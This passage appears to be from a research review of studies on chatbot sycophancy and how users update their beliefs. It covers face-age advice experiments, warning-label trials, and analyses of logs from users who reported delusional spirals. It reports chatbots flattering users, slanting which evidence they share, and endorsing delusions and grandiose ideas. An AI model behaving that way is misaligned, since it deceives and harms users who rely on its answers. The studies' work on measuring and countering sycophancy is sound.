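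The researchers also did not ask participants how they thought the AI chose its sequences. This matters because a naive user, who thinks the AI draws sequences at random from those that fit the rule, should have become far more confident than participants did. Such a user would consider 8-10-12 about 2,600 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the true one, because the numbers from 1 to 100 give 125,000 ordered triples of even numbers but only 48 that go up by two. Yet confidence rose by only 9.5 points. Some participants may already have been too confident for a large rise, and others may have realised that the AI was fitting its examples to their guess.

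Unequal dropout is a smaller concern. In the random group, 16.1% of people left before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the AI confirmed. Even if we count everyone who left as a failure, about 25% of the random group found the rule. The stakes were low, since participants earned $1.10 for a task that typically took five minutes. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that people may respond differently when a conversation touches on their political or social beliefs.

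### Whether people follow Bayes' rule

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people combine an AI's advice with their own judgement. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) In each of 160 rounds, 377 people saw a photograph of a face and stated the probability that the person was over 21. They then received an AI's advice, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 usable pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

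About half the participants knew nothing about the AI. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time, and that it correctly identified about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. These figures are enough to apply Bayes' rule if the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's own impression of the face. "Over 21" should then multiply the participant's odds that the person is over 21 by about 2.75, and "Under 21" should divide them by 4. The table compares our calculation with what people did on average across both groups. Its two middle rows use the midpoints of the ranges 40–50% and 50–60%.

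| AI's advice | Belief in "over 21" before | Belief after | Belief after, by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 21 | 2.5% | 31.8% | 7% |
| Over 21 | 45% | 53% | 69% |
| Under 21 | 55% | 47% | 23% |
| Under 21 | 97.6% | 77.6% | 91% |

People reacted too much to advice that contradicted a firm belief and too little when they were unsure. They left 78.6% of their answers unchanged, mostly when the AI agreed with them. Their final answers were on the right side of 50% in 66.2% of cases, up from 61.8% before the advice but well below the AI's 76.3%.

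A different rule describes these averages better. After hearing "Over 21", a person who is already at least 68% sure that the face is over 21 keeps her belief. Otherwise she moves about 40% of the way up to 68%. After "Under 21", she keeps her belief if it is at or below 41%, and otherwise moves about 40% of the way down to 41%. This rule captured 95% of the predictable variation in average beliefs, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule that allows for several common biases. When the researchers sorted participants into two types, though, they estimated that about a third were closer to the Bayesian version.

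Giving people figures on the AI's accuracy barely changed how they updated their beliefs or how accurate they thought the AI was. At the end, those who had received the figures thought it was right 68% of the time, compared with 67% among the others.

This suggests that disclosing a rate may not help much if users must work out for themselves how much weight an answer deserves. Disclosures that don't require this correction, such as counts of the evidence on each side, look more promising, as do direct changes to the assistant. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need to know how reliable the AI is in a particular case, or how its judgement relates to their own.

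The results also cast doubt on the predictions of false certainty. Suppose a user in the running example starts at 50% and applies the threshold rule to every answer. Her belief will stay between 41% and 68%, whatever mix of answers she hears, so she will never become certain of either a falsehood or the truth. Applying the rule to many answers to the same question goes beyond what the experiment tested, because participants received only one piece of advice about each face.

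The AI in this experiment gave its verdict without regard to the participant's opinion and presented no evidence, so it was neither sycophantic nor selective. Participants who received no information also had a roughly accurate idea of how often it was right, so disclosure had little to correct. Telling people that an assistant leaves out contrary facts might have a much larger effect if they had assumed it was impartial.

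### Warnings and less agreeable assistants

Whether sycophancy appears harmful depends partly on what researchers compare it with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the conflict, and more convinced that they were right, than people whose AI was not sycophantic. That comparison cannot show whether a typical chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot.

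In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 people each faced ten of thirty problems, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then made their choice either without a chatbot or after talking to GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for about three minutes. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning.

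A naive user who counted them all as new evidence would move further in the direction she was leaning. Instead, the chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect on choices, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to drive the choices apart. When the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, it lost most of its moderating effect, and people's choices no longer differed detectably from choices made without it.

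Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a sycophantic chatbot may supply enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. Suppose it gives a user three points for her view and two against, but she has already thought of two of the three in favour. She learns one new point for her view and two new points against it, so she should become less sure. The running example leaves out this possibility because every answer in it brings new evidence. A short conversation about a new decision may therefore help people even if months of talk about a favourite theory would not.

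Results on political attitudes show a similar contrast. Batista and Griffiths cite Rathje and colleagues (2025), who found that brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in that study.

Making an assistant less agreeable doesn't necessarily make users less confident. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective chatbot with an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones. Users' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the chatbots. Users rated the objective chatbot lower for respect (3.66) than the most sycophantic one (4.47). In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, confidence and accuracy both rose, so higher confidence after a conversation is not by itself a sign of harm.

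Some users reject correction. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot corrected one participant's mistaken theory of what was wrong with a model. The participant ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed. The user in Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model behaves the same way when she judges a source by her own opinion.

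The wording of an answer also affects how much it changes beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated statements before and after reading an AI's response. On matters of opinion, the response was equally likely to support or oppose the participant's view. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most, so the same evidence can have different effects depending on how it is presented. A surprising number of people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it supported. Tests therefore have to check how participants interpret each answer.

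The largest of these studies, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. Each of the other groups saw one of three labels: a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a statement that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

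The plain AI notice, similar to the one the EU's Article 50 requires, had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result by Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warnings did not reduce the overconfidence caused by sycophancy in political discussions.

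The trial does not rule out a small benefit. People who saw the explicit warnings rated themselves 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations less in the right, and the confidence intervals extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. It was also not known who was actually at fault, so a lower rating would not always have been an improvement.

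The warnings may have failed because, as in the earlier analysis, a general warning gives the user too little information to correct her belief. They may also have failed because sycophancy works by making people feel understood and cared for, a possibility Ibrahim and colleagues raise. The warnings left those feelings unchanged. To tell these explanations apart, a trial would have to give some users the information they need to correct for the bias.

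### What the conversation logs show

Experiments on ordinary volunteers are short and mild compared with the cases that prompted concern about delusional spirals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of them came from a support group, and journalists referred others. An AI model checked every message for 28 features, and its judgements agreed with the researchers' own 77.9% of the time in a sample they compared.

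More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by this coding, and in 37.5% the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. Around half the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. All 19 users expressed affection for the chatbot and treated it as sentient at some point. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. One participant died by suicide.

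The 70% figure is not an estimate of the sycophancy rate π, because the coding includes messages that only restate the user's point to show understanding, and these may contain no evidence for or against anything. There is also no comparison group. If chatbots flatter users equally often in long conversations that end well, flattery cannot explain why these conversations ended badly.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used 390,447 messages from 19 people, recruited through the same support group and media contacts, to study who influences whom. In their model, the log odds that a message endorses a delusion are

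$$\alpha + \sum_m \beta_m z_m.$$

α is the speaker's baseline, and the sum covers the influence of the other party's messages and the speaker's own. Each z rises after a delusional message and then decays, and β converts it into log odds. The table gives the estimates.

| Influence | Strength β | Turns until half is gone | Average effect on log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
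| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on her own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the logs much worse. This supports the idea of a feedback loop like the one in Chandra and colleagues' model. For a typical user with no other influences, adding the full 1.25 would raise the chance of a delusional message from about 5% to 15%.

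The largest average effect was the chatbot's influence on itself, which Chandra and colleagues' model does not include. The running example shows why this omission could matter. Suppose an assistant repeats the side it took in its last answer half the time and is otherwise impartial. In the long run, 60% of its answers still support a true claim, so a naive user eventually learns the truth. But long one-sided streaks become common, and her chance of being 99% sure of the falsehood at some point rises from 0.8% to about 17%.

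Mehta and colleagues measured what people wrote rather than what they believed, and someone can remain convinced of a theory while writing about something else. The short half-lives therefore don't establish that users soon forget what a chatbot tells them, which would set them apart from a Bayesian, who keeps counting every answer.

These studies cannot show what share of chatbot users become delusional. The participants volunteered because they had suffered harm, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. Researchers could find nineteen such people whether one user in a thousand is affected or one in ten million.

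Researchers also cannot tell from the logs whether a user became more convinced because of a wrong assumption about the chatbot or for some other reason. She might think the chatbot is impartial, be ill, want the theory to be true, or be attached to the chatbot and not want to contradict it. Any of these could produce longer conversations and increasingly confident messages. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses, and neither study measured what users assumed about how the chatbot chose its answers.

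The order of messages doesn't solve this problem. If a user's illness is getting worse, her messages will become more delusional, and a chatbot that detects early signs may endorse the delusion before she states it fully. Its messages would then help predict hers even if they had no effect on her. Mehta and colleagues accept that their results don't prove causation, and note that it would be unethical to induce delusions in an experiment.

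The user's response to contrary evidence would be more revealing. A naive Bayesian would move back towards the truth if the chatbot began to supply honest evidence, whereas psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. Mehta and colleagues modelled the effect of messages that endorsed delusions and left the effect of refusals and corrections to future work.

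### The experiment that would settle most

No study so far meets all the requirements for a good test.

| Study | Is the truth known? | Is the selection rule controlled? | What did it measure about users' assumptions? | AI answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Yes | In some groups | Nothing | 2 |
| Kovach and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but nothing to select | Perceived accuracy | 1 |
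| Conlon and Schwardmann | For some problems | Through instructions to the AI | Whether users named flattery as a drawback of AI | About 4 or 5 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | No | Through instructions to the AI | Trust and perceived objectivity | 8 |
| Moore and colleagues | Not independently | No | Nothing | Often hundreds |

A better experiment could use the running example almost unchanged. Participants would judge an invented claim, such as that a fictional medicine works, and earn money for accurate beliefs. They would know that each piece of evidence points to the correct answer 60% of the time. A chatbot would present one piece per round for 100 rounds. This is feasible, since Kovach and colleagues' participants typically completed 160 rounds in 40 minutes.

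The researchers would randomly assign each person either an impartial chatbot or one that slants half its answers towards "false" by choosing which of three true items to share. If the claim is true, the three kinds of user discussed in this section should end up with very different beliefs.

| User | Typical belief in the claim after 100 answers, impartial chatbot | Same, slanted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
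| Naive | 99.97% | 0.06% |
| Knows the selection rule and corrects for it | 99.97% | 99.95% |
| Follows the threshold rule | Between 41% and 68% | Between 41% and 68% |

With the slanted chatbot, about 96% of naive users would favour the falsehood after 100 answers, while about 97% of users who fully corrected for the slant would favour the truth. A third group could talk to a chatbot that half the time invents support for the user's stated view. Naive users of that chatbot should split between the truth and the falsehood, with up to 31% becoming 99% sure of the falsehood.

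Within each group, some participants would be told nothing about the chatbot, while others would get a general warning, the full selection rule, or counts of the evidence on each side. The researchers would need about 170 people for each combination they compare to detect a fall from 50% to 35% in the share who end up favouring the falsehood.

The researchers could measure participants' assumptions by asking each one how likely the assistant's next answer is to support the claim if she says "true" and if she says "false". A naive user would give the same probability both times. The question might make people suspicious, as Enke's one-sentence hint did, so only half the participants should answer it during the conversation. The rest could answer at the end.

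Two further variations would help to separate the effects of motivation and attachment. Some participants could earn a bonus if the claim turned out to be true, giving them a reason to want to believe it. Others could receive the same evidence from a more affectionate chatbot. If neither change affected beliefs, motivation and attachment would be less likely explanations, at least for mild cases. After the last round, the researchers could reveal the selection rule to everyone and see whether people reinterpreted the earlier answers.

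Researchers would learn little from this experiment about illness or how often delusions occur. To study those, they would need to follow a large random sample of new chatbot users for months, with their consent, and assess their mental health before and after.
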